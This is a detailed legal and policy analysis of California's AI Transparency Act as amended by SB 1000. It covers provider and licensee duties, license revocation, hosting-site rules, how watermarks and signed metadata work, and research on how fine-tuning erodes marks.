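# Obligations of generative AI licensees under California SB 1000

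## The parties, the required marks and how a modification can remove them

The California AI Transparency Act (the Act) requires companies that make generative AI to put machine-readable marks in the images, video and audio their systems produce, so that anyone can check where a file came from. The state legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942. In 2025 AB 853 extended it to online platforms, camera makers and sites that host AI models, and in 2026 SB 1000 rewrote much of it. The first duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and SB 1000 changed many of them when it became law on 30 September.

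SB 1000 changes the rules for companies that license someone else's AI system and alter it so that it no longer meets the Act's requirements. Under the 2024 law, the maker had to revoke the license. Now, within 72 hours of learning that an identifiable licensee has made such a change, the maker (the "provider") must either end the licensee's authorization to use the system or send the licensee a notice. A licensee that receives the notice must either repair the system or stop using it and stop offering it to others, and must tell the provider within 96 hours which it did. If the licensee does not report back, or reports that it did neither, the provider must report it to the state Attorney General. These rules are in section 22757.3(b) of the Business and Professions Code, in the enacted text published in the legislative database of CalMatters (2026), a California news organization. Providers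 do not have to look for violations, but they must act on the ones they know about, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) points out.

Later parts of the Act depend on these marks. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942 and SB 1000, predicts in his press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that most people will notice little at first, while the files behind familiar websites start to carry information about their origin. From January 2027 large online platforms must let users inspect that information, and from 2028 new cameras and recorders must add their own. A platform can only show a mark that the file still carries, so if a licensee's system stops marking its output, no later step can supply the missing mark.

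### Makers, licensees and users

The Act calls the maker a "covered provider", meaning a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system (GenAI system) that is publicly accessible in California. Before SB 1000, the term covered only makers with over a million monthly users. A GenAI system is an AI that can generate synthetic content, "including text, images, video, and audio", that resembles its training data. The Act exempts products that offer only videogames without user-generated content and, until 1 January 2029, systems whose main purpose is assistive, such as voice tools for people who cannot speak.

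A third-party licensee is someone a provider licenses its system to. The Act does not define "license", and in practice companies get access to a model in three main ways.

- **Downloaded weights.** The weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, train it further and pass it on.
- **A hosted interface (API).** The model stays on the machines of the provider or a reseller. The customer's software sends a request over the internet and gets back a finished file.
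- **A white-label product.** The customer gets a complete tool to sell under its own brand, while the maker usually keeps running the model behind it.

The end user, who types a prompt and receives a picture, may have no idea which company's model made it.

A developer can distribute the same model through several channels at once. When Black Forest Labs (2025) released its image model FLUX.2 [dev], it put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and offered commercial licenses through its own website. It also named seven other companies that sell API access to the model. An app built on one of those seven services is two steps from Black Forest Labs, because the company selling API access is between them.

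Downloads can make the licensing chain much longer. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers some of the company's downloadable models, treats any fine-tuned version (one that someone has trained further) as a derivative under the same terms. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include a copy of the license, and the recipient then gets its rights directly from Black Forest Labs. So a hobbyist who downloads a stranger's fine-tuned FLUX model becomes a licensee of Black Forest Labs, even though the company may not know about either person. The license also makes users responsible for disclosing that output is AI-generated "to the extent required under applicable law", but it does not specify how.

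### What the mark must convey

The required mark is a "latent disclosure". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) defined "latent" as "present but not manifest", and "manifest" as easy for a person to perceive. SB 1000 deleted both definitions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, lists that deletion and the removal of the requirement that providers offer users a visible label. "Latent" probably keeps its old meaning, since the legislature did not replace the definition. A provider could argue that a visible mark now qualifies too, if software can read it. A caption alone would not qualify under either reading, because the mark has to work with a verification tool.

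The enacted text does define the disclosure by its contents. It must convey, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

- the name of the covered provider;
- the name and version information of the GenAI system;
- the time and date of the content's creation or alteration;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created or altered the content;
- from 1 January 2029, whether the system's main purpose is assistive.

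It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", compatible with the provider's verification tool, and compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards, though the Act does not name any.

The duty covers images, video and audio, alone or in combination, but not text, even though a text model counts as a GenAI system. The European Union's AI Act does cover text, so OpenAI watermarks the text that ChatGPT writes for users there. Elsewhere, OpenAI offers text watermarks as an option for business customers.

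The duty also applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". In SB 942, a similar qualifier applied only to the information in the mark and its resistance to removal. SB 1000 moved it to the front of the requirement, so a provider can now argue that any part of the requirement is infeasible, including compatibility with standards. It is unclear how much cost or loss of quality makes a mark infeasible.

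Finally, a provider need not mark content that its system changed only by "minor modification". The Act limits this term to changing brightness, contrast or color; sharpening; saturating; resizing; scaling; cropping; converting the file format; and removing noise. The exception applies only to edits to content, such as a picture or recording, though licensees could easily misread it as covering small changes to a model. A licensee who changes a few parameters has to check whether the modified system still complies, just as one who retrains the whole system does.

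Providers must offer the public a free disclosure verification tool that reads the marks. Anyone can upload a file or supply a link to find out whether the provider's system made or altered the content. The tool must display whatever it detects about the system and the content's authenticity, withhold personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed, and work from other software as well as from the provider's website. A provider may restrict access to protect security or prevent malicious use, and it may send users to another company's tool if that tool meets the same conditions. OpenAI already runs a public checker for images, audio files and PDFs. According to OpenAI, the checker looks for signed metadata and watermarks and reports which it found, if any. Finding neither does not show that a file was made without AI, since the file may have lost its marks or may come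 from another company's model.

### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the camera model and the time of a photograph. The leading format for AI output is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a generator finishes an image, software writes a record of which tool made it and when, and signs that record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature against the signer's public certificate, and the check fails if someone has tampered with the record. The record can hold every item on the Act's list. However, it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it, and OpenAI warns that everyday handling, such as converting a file, can remove it.

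An invisible watermark is embedded in the content itself. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for images. One neural network makes slight changes that encode a string of bits, and a second network is trained to read the string back. During training, the researchers distort the marked images in ways users commonly do, so that the second network learns to read the string despite such edits. The string is 64 bits long, about enough for eight letters, so it can hold an identifier but not a company name, a version and a time. The Act's permission to use a link therefore matters a good deal for watermarks.

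Each technique makes up for weaknesses in the other, so large makers tend to combine them. OpenAI puts both C2PA metadata and SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, on images from ChatGPT and its API, but uses only the watermark for audio. IPTC (2026), the standards body of the news industry, reports that the EU's code of practice on marking AI content also calls for signed metadata together with an imperceptible watermark, and that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of the metadata.

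Watermarks are harder to reconcile with the Act's requirement of industry standards. Fact checkers currently have to try each AI company's detector in turn. Signatories of the European code have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a shared way of directing a query to the right detector, according to IPTC, but California has set no such deadline.

### Where the mark is added, and which changes reach it

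A model's weights produce pixels or sound, which other software turns into a file. Metadata is attached to that file, so signed metadata always comes from outside the weights. A provider also cannot distribute its secret signing key with a downloadable model, because every recipient could then sign files in the provider's name. Watermarks can be added at different stages. Rebuffi and colleagues distinguish methods that mark the finished image, methods that steer the generation process, and methods that build the mark into the weights. How a licensee's modification affects a mark depends on which of these the provider chose and on whose computer the work happens.

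When a provider marks content on its own server, an API customer receives a file that is already marked. The customer can rewrite its prompts, redesign its app or put its own logo on the service without affecting the marking. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the company adds provenance metadata to images from its hosted services. However, a customer who accesses the same model another way may not receive marked files. OpenAI tells customers who use its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud that watermark coverage there varies by model and type of content.

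**The software that runs the model can add the marks.** A licensee who downloads the weights controls this software. The code that Black Forest Labs (2025) published for running FLUX.2 has an option to embed invisible watermarks. It does not add C2PA metadata, though the accompanying instructions recommend it. The licensee decides whether to use either. *OpenMarkX* (2025), a paper mainly about watermarking text from open models, makes the general point that a user who controls how a model runs can leave out any marking step that is separate from the model.

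When the software adds the watermark, a licensee can lose it without changing the model. Suppose a furniture retailer fine-tunes an image model heavily on its own catalog but keeps running it in the original software with the watermark switched on. Its images are still marked, because the software marks every image the model generates. If a second retailer leaves the weights unchanged but moves them to a faster program that has no marking step, its images will be unmarked.

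**In the weights.** A mark that the provider has trained into the model needs no separate marking step, so changing the software does not by itself remove it. Researchers therefore favor this method for open models, and the Portuguese law firm PLMJ notes that the European code also recommends it. Changes to the model can still remove the mark. Many image generators have two parts: one composes a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands it into pixels. (The "latent space" in the title of Rebuffi and colleagues' paper is this compressed version and is unrelated to the Act's "latent disclosure".) Rebuffi and colleagues found that a mark in the decoder is unaffected by changes to the composing part but is lost if the decoder is replaced. A mark in the composing part survives changes to the decoder, but further training of the composing part can erase it.

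Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes the composing part, so a licensee could accidentally weaken the mark while teaching a model a new drawing style. The Act makes no exception for accidents. The provider has to act only if it knows of the change, but the licensee's intentions are irrelevant.

Marks in the weights also carry a message that is fixed during training, so it is the same in every output. The message can identify the provider and the model, but not when a particular image was made. A maker of open-weight models still needs software it does not control to convey the full list, or has to argue that the rest is not technically feasible.

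Under SB 1000, a modified system may fail to comply even if it still marks its output. The test in the 2024 rule was whether the modified system was still capable of including the disclosure. SB 1000 uses a broader test, which is whether the system still "complies with this chapter". For example, if a fine-tuned model keeps marking its images with the name and version of the original, the mark is arguably wrong. The system also falls short if a licensee replaces the watermark with its own and the provider's verification tool cannot read it.

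The second retailer's case is harder, because the duty to act arises only when a licensee has "modified a licensed GenAI system". The Act defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system", which seems wide enough to include the program around the weights. On that reading, dropping the marking step is a modification. On a narrower reading, the licensed system is only what the provider handed over, so someone who runs bare weights in other software has modified nothing. The broad reading fits the Act's purpose better, since the narrow one would leave out one of the simplest ways for a mark to disappear. But the broad reading is hard to apply where the provider released weights with no mark in them and only suggested that users add one, because a system that never complied on its own can hardly "no longer" comply.

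## The 2024 rule: contract terms and revocation within 96 hours

In 2024, the California Legislature enacted SB 942, which dealt with licensees in the three short paragraphs of section 22757.3(c). These paragraphs applied only if the provider had more than a million monthly users. Because AB 853 postponed the Act's start, they were in force for less than two months before SB 1000 replaced them.

A provider that licensed its system had to "require by contract that the licensee maintain the system's capability" to include the latent disclosure. If the provider discovered that a licensee had modified the system so that it was "no longer capable" of including one, the provider had to revoke the license within 96 hours. After revocation, the licensee had to stop using the system.

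The contract term required a licensee only to keep the system capable of adding the latent disclosure. Read literally, it let a licensee keep the provider's marking code but switch it off, and so publish unmarked images without losing its license. A court might have read "capability" more strictly, since a marking feature is useless if nobody turns it on. SB 942 also made providers offer users a visible label, but these paragraphs did not stop a licensee from removing that option.

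The provider had 96 hours to revoke the license after learning of a change, with no exception for weekends. A provider that learned of a change at five on a Friday afternoon had until five on Tuesday. The statute gave the licensee no separate period to stop using the system. Law firms did not all read it this way. Jones Day's *California Enacts AI Transparency Law Requiring Disclosures for AI Content* (2024) followed the text, describing a lawsuit as possible once a licensee continued using the system after revocation. Orrick's *Navigating the California AI Transparency Act* (2025) gave clients two different deadlines, neither of which is in the statute. It said in one place that the licensee had to stop during the 96 hours, and in another that it had 96 hours after revocation.

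The provider did not have to warn the licensee, hear its side or wait for a repair before revoking the license. The statute also did not prevent the provider from granting a new license the next day. The licensee only had to cease "using" the system, so a company that stopped running its modified model but left it online for others to download had arguably complied.

### What each side risked

The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue a provider that broke the rule for $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a new violation. A provider that revoked a license ten days late could therefore owe $50,000, plus the plaintiff's legal fees.

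The same officials could sue a licensee only if it kept using the system after the provider revoked its license, and only for an injunction (a court order to stop) and reasonable attorney's fees and costs. Disabling the marks broke the licensee's contract with the provider but did not by itself violate the Act, unless the licensee was big enough to count as a provider too.

AB 853, which amended the California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), made it less clear whether a licensee that ignored a revocation owed the $5,000 penalty. It changed the penalty clause from "a covered provider that violates this chapter" to "a violator of this chapter". Ignoring a revocation violated the chapter, so the new wording might have covered licensees. However, AB 853 kept the separate injunction clause for licensees, which would add little if they already owed penalties. Its list of those who commit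 a new violation each day also includes providers, large platforms and camera makers but not licensees. The injunction, an older and milder remedy, was therefore probably still the only one against licensees. No court has ruled on the question.

### How the rule entered the bill

Senator Becker's bill began in January 2024 with little more than a general title about consumer protection. The March version already had a clause on licensees. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis for the April hearing, states that the clause was meant to deter tampering with the marks. It also notes that the bill as a whole largely followed the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a federal proposal by Senators Schatz and Kennedy.

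This early clause was broader and vaguer than the final one. The California Legislature kept it in the May text, which required providers to "implement reasonable procedures to prevent downstream use" of their systems without the marks. Those procedures had to include a contract term and "terminating access" when the provider had "reason to believe" that a licensee had removed a required disclosure.

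The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the clause in June. It removed the general duty to have reasonable procedures and required the provider to know of the change, when a well-founded suspicion had been enough before. It also required that the licensee had modified the system, because under the earlier wording a customer who removed the mark from a single finished picture might have lost access. The committee replaced "terminating access" with revoking the license, which suits downloads better because a provider cannot take back weights already on someone's computer but can withdraw permission to use them. It set the deadline at 72 hours and added the licensee's duty to stop and the injunction.

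The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the analysis that accompanied these amendments, explains their approach under the heading "Effect on open source". The committee considered a requirement for unremovable marking features incompatible with open-source software, which anyone may alter. It chose to leave removal technically possible but attach legal consequences to it. The licensee promises not to remove the feature, loses the license if it does, and faces a lawsuit if it keeps using the system. The committee called this "a relatively light touch" as a way to act against users of open-source AI and recommended it to the writers of other bills. The analysis does not address whether an open-source license can be revoked at all.

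Amendments in July gave city attorneys and county counsel the power to sue providers and removed district attorneys from the list of officials who could sue licensees. The revocation deadline was still 72 hours in the text that the California Legislature published on 19 August. It is 96 hours in the final text, so the last amendment, on 23 August, added the extra day. The bill contains no reason for the change.

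Critics at the time mostly focused on issues other than the licensee clause. TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), a letter the technology trade group and three other business associations sent a week before the June hearing, argued that watermarks were unreliable and that federal standards should come first. It did not object to the licensee clause, which was then at its broadest, though the associations said their members were still reviewing the bill. Alan Kyle, a policy specialist writing in Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder*, complained that the bill applied only to AI businesses and not to people who abuse open-source AI. His complaint overlooks the licensee clause, which the committee had written with open-source software in mind. But he was partly right, because a person who abused a downloaded model risked no penalty under the clause.

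### A customer, a stranger and an accident

The rule worked best when the licensee was a company that had signed a contract and could be identified and located. For example, a design firm might run a provider's image model on its own servers and deliberately remove the marking step to make it faster. Within 96 hours of finding out, the provider would send a letter revoking the license, and the firm would have to shut the service down. If it refused, the provider could sue for breach of contract and the Attorney General could ask for an injunction.

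The Act required providers to revoke licenses but, as Orrick pointed out, did not require their contracts to give them the right to do so. Orrick advised adding that right. It was also unclear whether the required terms had to go into contracts signed before the Act took effect. A provider with an old contract and no right to end it early could have had to choose between a daily penalty and a customer's claim for breach. It would presumably have argued that the law left it no choice, but a contractual right to revoke would have been safer than relying on that defense. Orrick also suggested audit rights, limits on modification, and a promise by the licensee to cover the provider's losses. Even licensees that never touched the marks would have had to negotiate over all of these terms.

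Someone known only by a username might download a provider's open weights, train out the watermark and post the result. A provider that sees the post knows that a licensee has disabled the watermark. The 2024 text of SB 942 required the provider to revoke that person's license, even if it could not identify them, but did not specify how. A message to the account or a public notice might have been enough, but the person could still keep the files or download them again under another username, and an injunction is of little use until officials find out whom to sue. SB 1000 later limited the duty to revoke to an "identifiable" licensee.

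People who download the altered copy also use a system without marks, but the duty to revoke applied only to licensees who had modified the system themselves. If each downloader gets a license directly from the provider, as under the Black Forest Labs terms, revoking the license of the person who altered the system does not affect theirs.

Anonymous downloaders of open-source models appear to be licensees, since a public license is still a license and the committee wrote SB 942's contract clause specifically to deal with open-source releases. If downloaders were not licensees, the clause would fail to do so. The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a blog post on the August 2026 draft of SB 1000, argues instead that a developer who publishes weights under a permissive license has "no licensees in the relevant sense". SB 942's requirement that terms be set "by contract" gives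 this argument some support, since it suggests a deal with a particular customer.

The rule was harshest on licensees who removed the marks by accident. A small studio might fine-tune a licensed model on its own drawings and unknowingly erase a watermark that the provider had trained into the weights. Under SB 942, the provider had to revoke the license even if the studio had meant no harm and was willing to repair the system. A sympathetic provider could gain some time by saying that it did not yet "know" what had happened while it investigated, and call the studio in the meantime. If the studio restored the marks before the deadline, the provider could also argue that the system again had the required capability and that it no longer had a reason to revoke. The text does not clearly support this second argument, since the duty arose from a modification that had already happened.

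The rule also discouraged licensees from reporting their own mistakes, because a report gave the provider the knowledge that required it to revoke the license. A licensee that said nothing, whether or not it fixed the problem, kept its license as long as nobody else noticed.

### Licenses that cannot be revoked

The Apache License 2.0, a common open-source license for software and model weights, gives every recipient a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license" to copy, change and distribute the work. If a provider had released a model under this license and then learned that a recipient had removed the marks, it would have been legally required to revoke a license it had granted as irrevocable. Removing the marks would not have broken the license, which allows changes of any kind. Someone replying to the Software Freedom Conservancy on social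 media concluded that a provider that revoked such a license would itself be in breach.

A provider that followed SB 942 from the start had to put the marking term in the license, so the direct clash concerned models that providers had already released. But a license that forbids removing a feature is not open source as developers normally use the term, so large providers could no longer release new image, video or audio models under the plain Apache text.

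This objection became prominent in June 2026, during the debate on SB 1000, when GitHub, the code-hosting company, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. GitHub argued that developers can build on each other's code only because nobody can later withdraw permission to use it. If a license can end because of a state law, a project that depends on the code has to worry about every component.

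Kühn (2026) rejects this argument for both the 2024 law and the SB 1000 draft in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes free software. Kühn accepts that permissive licenses such as MIT are irrevocable, but says they let a distributor add terms, so a company could release a model under MIT plus a marking requirement. The GPL, which requires modified versions to stay under the same terms, ends automatically for anyone who violates it. It also requires a distributor who cannot obey both the GPL and another legal obligation to stop distributing. Kühn also argues that none of the widely used AI systems are open source.

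Licensors can add terms to future releases, but this does not help with copies that people already hold, and an MIT license with a restriction on changes no longer gives users the freedom that made them choose MIT. The GPL argument seems weaker. The GPL ends when someone breaks its terms, and removing a watermark does not break them. A duty to stop distributing is also different from a power to cancel the rights of people who already have the software.

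Kühn's last point matters more for the 2024 rule. The Build estimates that perhaps a dozen companies had over a million monthly users, so few open-source releases can have been affected. For any that were, the conflict could have made the whole rule ineffective. The licensee had to stop using the system only after the provider had revoked the license. If a court held that an irrevocable license stays in force whatever the provider announces, the licensee could keep using the system and there would be no ground for an injunction. Alternatively, a court could hold that the Act itself overrode the license and made the revocation effective. SB 942 did not say so, though it is hard to see why the legislature would order a revocation that had no effect.

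### The case for revocation

A provider could revoke a license within days on its own evidence, without involving a regulator, while a government lawyer would first have to hear about the problem, investigate it and go to court. Providers are also well placed to notice a missing mark because they run the tools that look for it, and the daily penalty gave them a reason to enforce the terms even against a valuable customer.

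In a letter on the SB 1000 draft, WITNESS (2026), a civil society group that helps people record and verify audiovisual evidence, argued for keeping license termination. It says that once a licensee has removed the disclosures, the provider's compliance "protects no one" and ending the license is the only tool left. It also argues that if licensees face no consequences, only some AI content will carry marks, and people will learn that the marks are unreliable.

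That argument is most convincing for hosted services, where revoking a license means closing an account, which stops the unmarked images that day. With downloaded weights, the licensee can ignore the revocation notice until a court steps in. WITNESS is right that SB 942 had no other way to stop a licensee, but this was partly because the law let officials seek an injunction only after the provider had revoked the license. If the provider didn't notice the breach, officials had no claim under these paragraphs against anyone. If it noticed and did nothing, officials could penalize it only if they could prove what it knew, and the licensee could meanwhile keep using the system.

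## 2025: open models, hosting sites and the durability of marks

In 2025 the legislature kept the revocation rule unchanged but gave companies more time to prepare for it. AB 853, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that became law on 13 October 2025, moved the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the new date was meant to match the timetable of the European Union's AI Act, whose marking rules were due that month.

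AB 853 also addressed a gap in the licensee rule. A provider can revoke the license of someone who strips the marks from a downloaded model, but it cannot take down the altered copy they post on another company's website. From 1 January 2027, the law therefore bars websites that offer models for download from knowingly offering one that fails to place the required disclosures. This duty concerns the model itself, so it applies even if nobody can identify the uploader.

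### What a hosting site may not do

The rule is a single sentence in section 22757.3.2, which the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added to the Act. Under it, a "GenAI system hosting platform" may not offer a system that it knows fails to add disclosures "pursuant to Section 22757.3".

The Act defines a slightly different term, "GenAI hosting platform", and its definition is missing a word. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025), reads it as any website or application from which Californians can download the source code or weights of a GenAI system, free or paid. These drafting errors are unlikely to exempt a host from the duty. The Build names Hugging Face and GitHub as the obvious targets but notes that the definition has no minimum size, so it also covers a university's mirror site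 or a small project's release page.

An earlier version was much stricter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2025 analysis describes a ban that covered any website offering a GenAI system "for use", whether or not the site knew the marks were missing. The marks also had to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and a separate clause banned software made mainly to remove them. The Consumer Technology Association, which opposed the bill, objected that the legislature was acting "before the tools for compliance are widely available".

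The legislature later limited the definition of a host to sites that offer downloads. The amendments of 5 September added the word "knowingly" and the 2027 start date, cut the wording about permanence from the hosting duty, and dropped the ban on removal software (successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 853*, 2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) described these amendments as narrowing the bill but gave no reason for the changes to the hosting duty.

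Under the final text, disclosures "pursuant to Section 22757.3" presumably have to meet all of that section's criteria, including permanence. A host could still argue from this history that a hosted system only has to place a mark, even a fragile one, but the text gives that argument little support.

It is also unclear whether the duty covers models that a site runs for its visitors. Hugging Face offers downloads, which makes it a host, but it also lets people try many models in the browser. The ban's wording is "make available", with no reference to downloads, so read literally it would also bar Hugging Face from knowingly running an unmarked image generator. The narrower reading, that the ban covers only downloads, fits better with the legislature's decision to remove "use" from the definition.

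### What "knowingly" demands

The Act does not define "knowingly". In law, the word usually means that a person is aware of the relevant facts, even if they do not know that their conduct is illegal. On that reading, a host must act once it knows that a particular model does not place the marks. It might learn this from a complaint, its own tests, or a model description that advertises images without watermarks.

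The section does not require hosts to run tests. It does not seem to imply such a duty either, because "knowingly" would mean very little if hosts had to inspect every file. A plaintiff could argue otherwise, since SB 1000 expressly says that providers need not monitor their licensees but does not say the same about hosts. A host that received a credible complaint and deliberately avoided checking it would be taking a risk, because courts often treat willful blindness as knowledge.

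General knowledge is a bigger problem for hosts, because any experienced host knows that whole families of open models have no mark in their weights. If that knowledge is enough, hosts will have to remove most open image models in January. According to The Build, either the words "technically feasible" excuse open-weight models from the marking requirement, or "open weights are simply illegal to publish in California".

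The second possibility is hard to reconcile with section 22757.3.2, which forbids hosts from offering some model weights but implies that they will continue to offer others. A more plausible reading is that the prohibition applies only if the host knows about the specific system and the system lacks a mark it could feasibly have had, such as an altered copy of a model whose original had a watermark in its weights. Text-only models should fall outside the prohibition on any reading, because section 22757.3 does not require marks on text.

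### The cross-reference after SB 1000

SB 1000 did not amend the hosting duty, but it rearranged section 22757.3, which the duty cites. In the enacted text published by CalMatters, the latent disclosure moved from subdivision (b) to (a), and the licensee rule from (c) to (b). The hosting duty still works because it cites the whole section.

However, the disclosures it refers to have changed. In 2025 Mayer Brown listed both the optional visible label and the latent disclosure among the disclosures a hosted system had to place. Only the latent disclosure remains. The August draft of SB 1000 would have broken a more specific reference elsewhere in the Act. The Build pointed out that the clause on injunctions against licensees still referred to subdivision (c), which no longer contained the licensee rule. The legislature removed the injunction clause from the final text.

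SB 1000 also widened the hosting duty by removing the million-user threshold, so hosts now have to consider models from any maker anywhere. A host that breaks the rule owes $5,000 per violation. Hosts are not listed among the parties that commit a new violation each day, so the penalty may not grow while a model stays online, but a court could count each model or each download separately.

### Marks in products built on other companies' models

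The best evidence on how often marks reach the public comes from *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), a Maastricht University survey of 50 widely used image generators. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig chose the products from the top results in Google and Apple's App Store and from popular models and apps on Hugging Face. They generated at least two images with each product, one of "A PhD student" and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then examined the metadata, ran the public detectors they could find, and read each company's documentation and any published code.

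| Kind of product | Tested | Marked | Marked only some images | No mark found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company runs its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Product uses another company's model through an API | 15 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Product under its own brand, base model not named | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| All | 50 | 14 | 5 | 31 |

Some machine-readable mark was present in 19 products (38%). Of the 10 companies that ran their own models, 8 marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40, and 5 of those 11 did so only some of the time.

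Most of the products that named their base model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which have both used the same open-source watermarking library in some of their models. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that library's watermark in six products whose makers did not mention it. These makers may have left the original marking code switched on. The researchers could not find the watermark in many other products built on the two developers' models.

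These figures may leave out some watermarks, because the survey could detect only those with a public detector. Some apps had no download button, and saving the image another way may have removed its metadata. On the other hand, the survey counted a product as marked if the company said it marked its images. The survey also took place before marking was compulsory in California or Europe, so more companies may mark their output now.

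The survey also does not establish why the marks were missing. A company may have removed the marking step, moved the model to other software, or used a model that never had a mark. The licensee rule applies only if the licensee modified the system, so it would not have covered some of these unmarked products.

### The number of modified models

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted fine-tuned image models for their study *Deepfakes on Demand*. They began with Civitai, a hosting site popular with people who fine-tune such models, and collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". The tag almost always meant the model imitated a real person. There were 34,439 of these models, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. They came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had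 posted only one. One account had posted 975.

The researchers then looked at 15,349 versions of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out rarely downloaded models and plain copies. They labeled each version by hand from its name and description and found that 29% of the Flux versions and 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions were made to depict identifiable people.

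For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, so their study provides no evidence about watermarks. It shows how many models a provider or host would have to check. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and only a few months later the researchers counted 4,358 versions of it. At ten minutes per model, one person would need about 18 working weeks to check them all for a watermark, and by then many new ones would have appeared. The counts are two years old, and hosts may have changed their policies since.

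The researchers also found almost 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face, even though the site prohibited content that depicted people without their consent. They concluded that it probably acted mainly on complaints. Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material, which the researchers took as a sign that active enforcement can work.

It is harder for a host to spot a model that has lost its watermark than one made for deepfakes. The researchers could recognize a deepfake model from its name or description, but an uploader who has accidentally erased a watermark will not mention it. To find out, the host has to run the model and test its output, which section 22757.3.2 does not require.

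Four fifths of the celebrity models were LoRA adapters. An adapter is a small file that a user loads with the original model to change its output without altering its weights. An adapter cannot generate anything by itself, so a host could argue that it is not a "GenAI system" and that the host may offer it freely. The competing reading is that an adapter contains part of a modified system's weights, and that people download it only to run that system. The host's argument follows the wording more closely, but it would leave most of the models in the Civitai count outside the hosting duty.

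### Whether marks in the weights survive fine-tuning

Most of the detailed experiments involve text models, whose output the Act does not require anyone to mark. The results still help show how a mark in a model's weights fades during ordinary use, although the exact numbers will differ for images.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) made the first systematic comparison of watermark durability in open models, in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. They tested existing watermarks against four common changes: storing the weights less precisely to save memory, deleting less important weights, blending two models, and fine-tuning. People make these changes for reasons unrelated to watermarks. Most of the watermarks survived some of the changes, but the researchers concluded that none was truly durable.

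Newer methods last longer but still fade. *OpenMarkX* tests its watermark in Llama-3-8B, an open-weight text model from Meta, by fine-tuning the model on a public collection of instructions and answers. The detector, set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, recognized 54.3% of the model's texts after 300 training steps and 16.9% after 1,500. The best earlier method did worse at every stage.

*OpenStamp* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an older model, Llama-2-7B. The researchers tested four watermarks, including their own, after every 500 steps of fine-tuning, up to 2,500 steps. All four became harder to detect, though their own held up best. The paper also describes an earlier finding that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can weaken the mark in its answers to instructions while leaving it strong in general text. Someone who tests such a model only on general text could easily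 conclude that the mark is intact.

There is less evidence on image models, which matter more for the Act. *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that built-in marks held up well against direct attempts to evade detection but were vulnerable to attacks involving fine-tuning. These attacks were deliberate, so they do not show how often an ordinary user would erase a mark by accident. Rebuffi and colleagues' results suggest that accidental erasure can happen.

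*LoRAGuard* (2025) reports a better result. Its watermark for Stable Diffusion adapters survived further training, although that training used only about ten images. The watermark is for proving ownership. An adapter's owner can query a product to find out whether it uses the adapter. The watermark does not label each image, so it would not satisfy the Act, but a similar method might help a provider find out which products run on its model.

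The Act does not specify how often a detector must succeed, which makes the gradual loss of a mark hard to judge legally. Section 22757.3 requires a mark in "any" image, video or audio that the system creates, so a fine-tuned model whose mark is detectable in only half of its images seems to violate this requirement. But no detector is perfect even with an unmodified model, so a court would have to allow some failures, probably under the words "technically feasible". Until someone sets a limit, a provider may know that a licensee has weakened the mark without knowing whether the system still complies.

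### What a provider is likely to find out

A provider will often have no easy way to learn that a licensee's system has stopped marking its output, because the mark is also what would have linked an image to the provider's model.

The provider could look for its model's name instead, but 15 of the 50 products in the Maastricht survey did not disclose which model they used. Testing several outputs does not always help either. In the *OpenMarkX* experiment, a fine-tuned model's mark had weakened so much that a detector recognized only 16.9% of the model's outputs. At that rate, if each output has the same independent chance of detection, someone who tests five will find no mark about 40% of the time and could easily conclude that the product runs on a different model.

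Providers will therefore mostly rely on others to tell them. A customer may admit a mistake, a competitor or journalist may complain, or an uploader may openly advertise a version without watermarks. The rule should work reasonably well in these cases, but it will probably miss most accidental changes, since the licensee may not know about them either.

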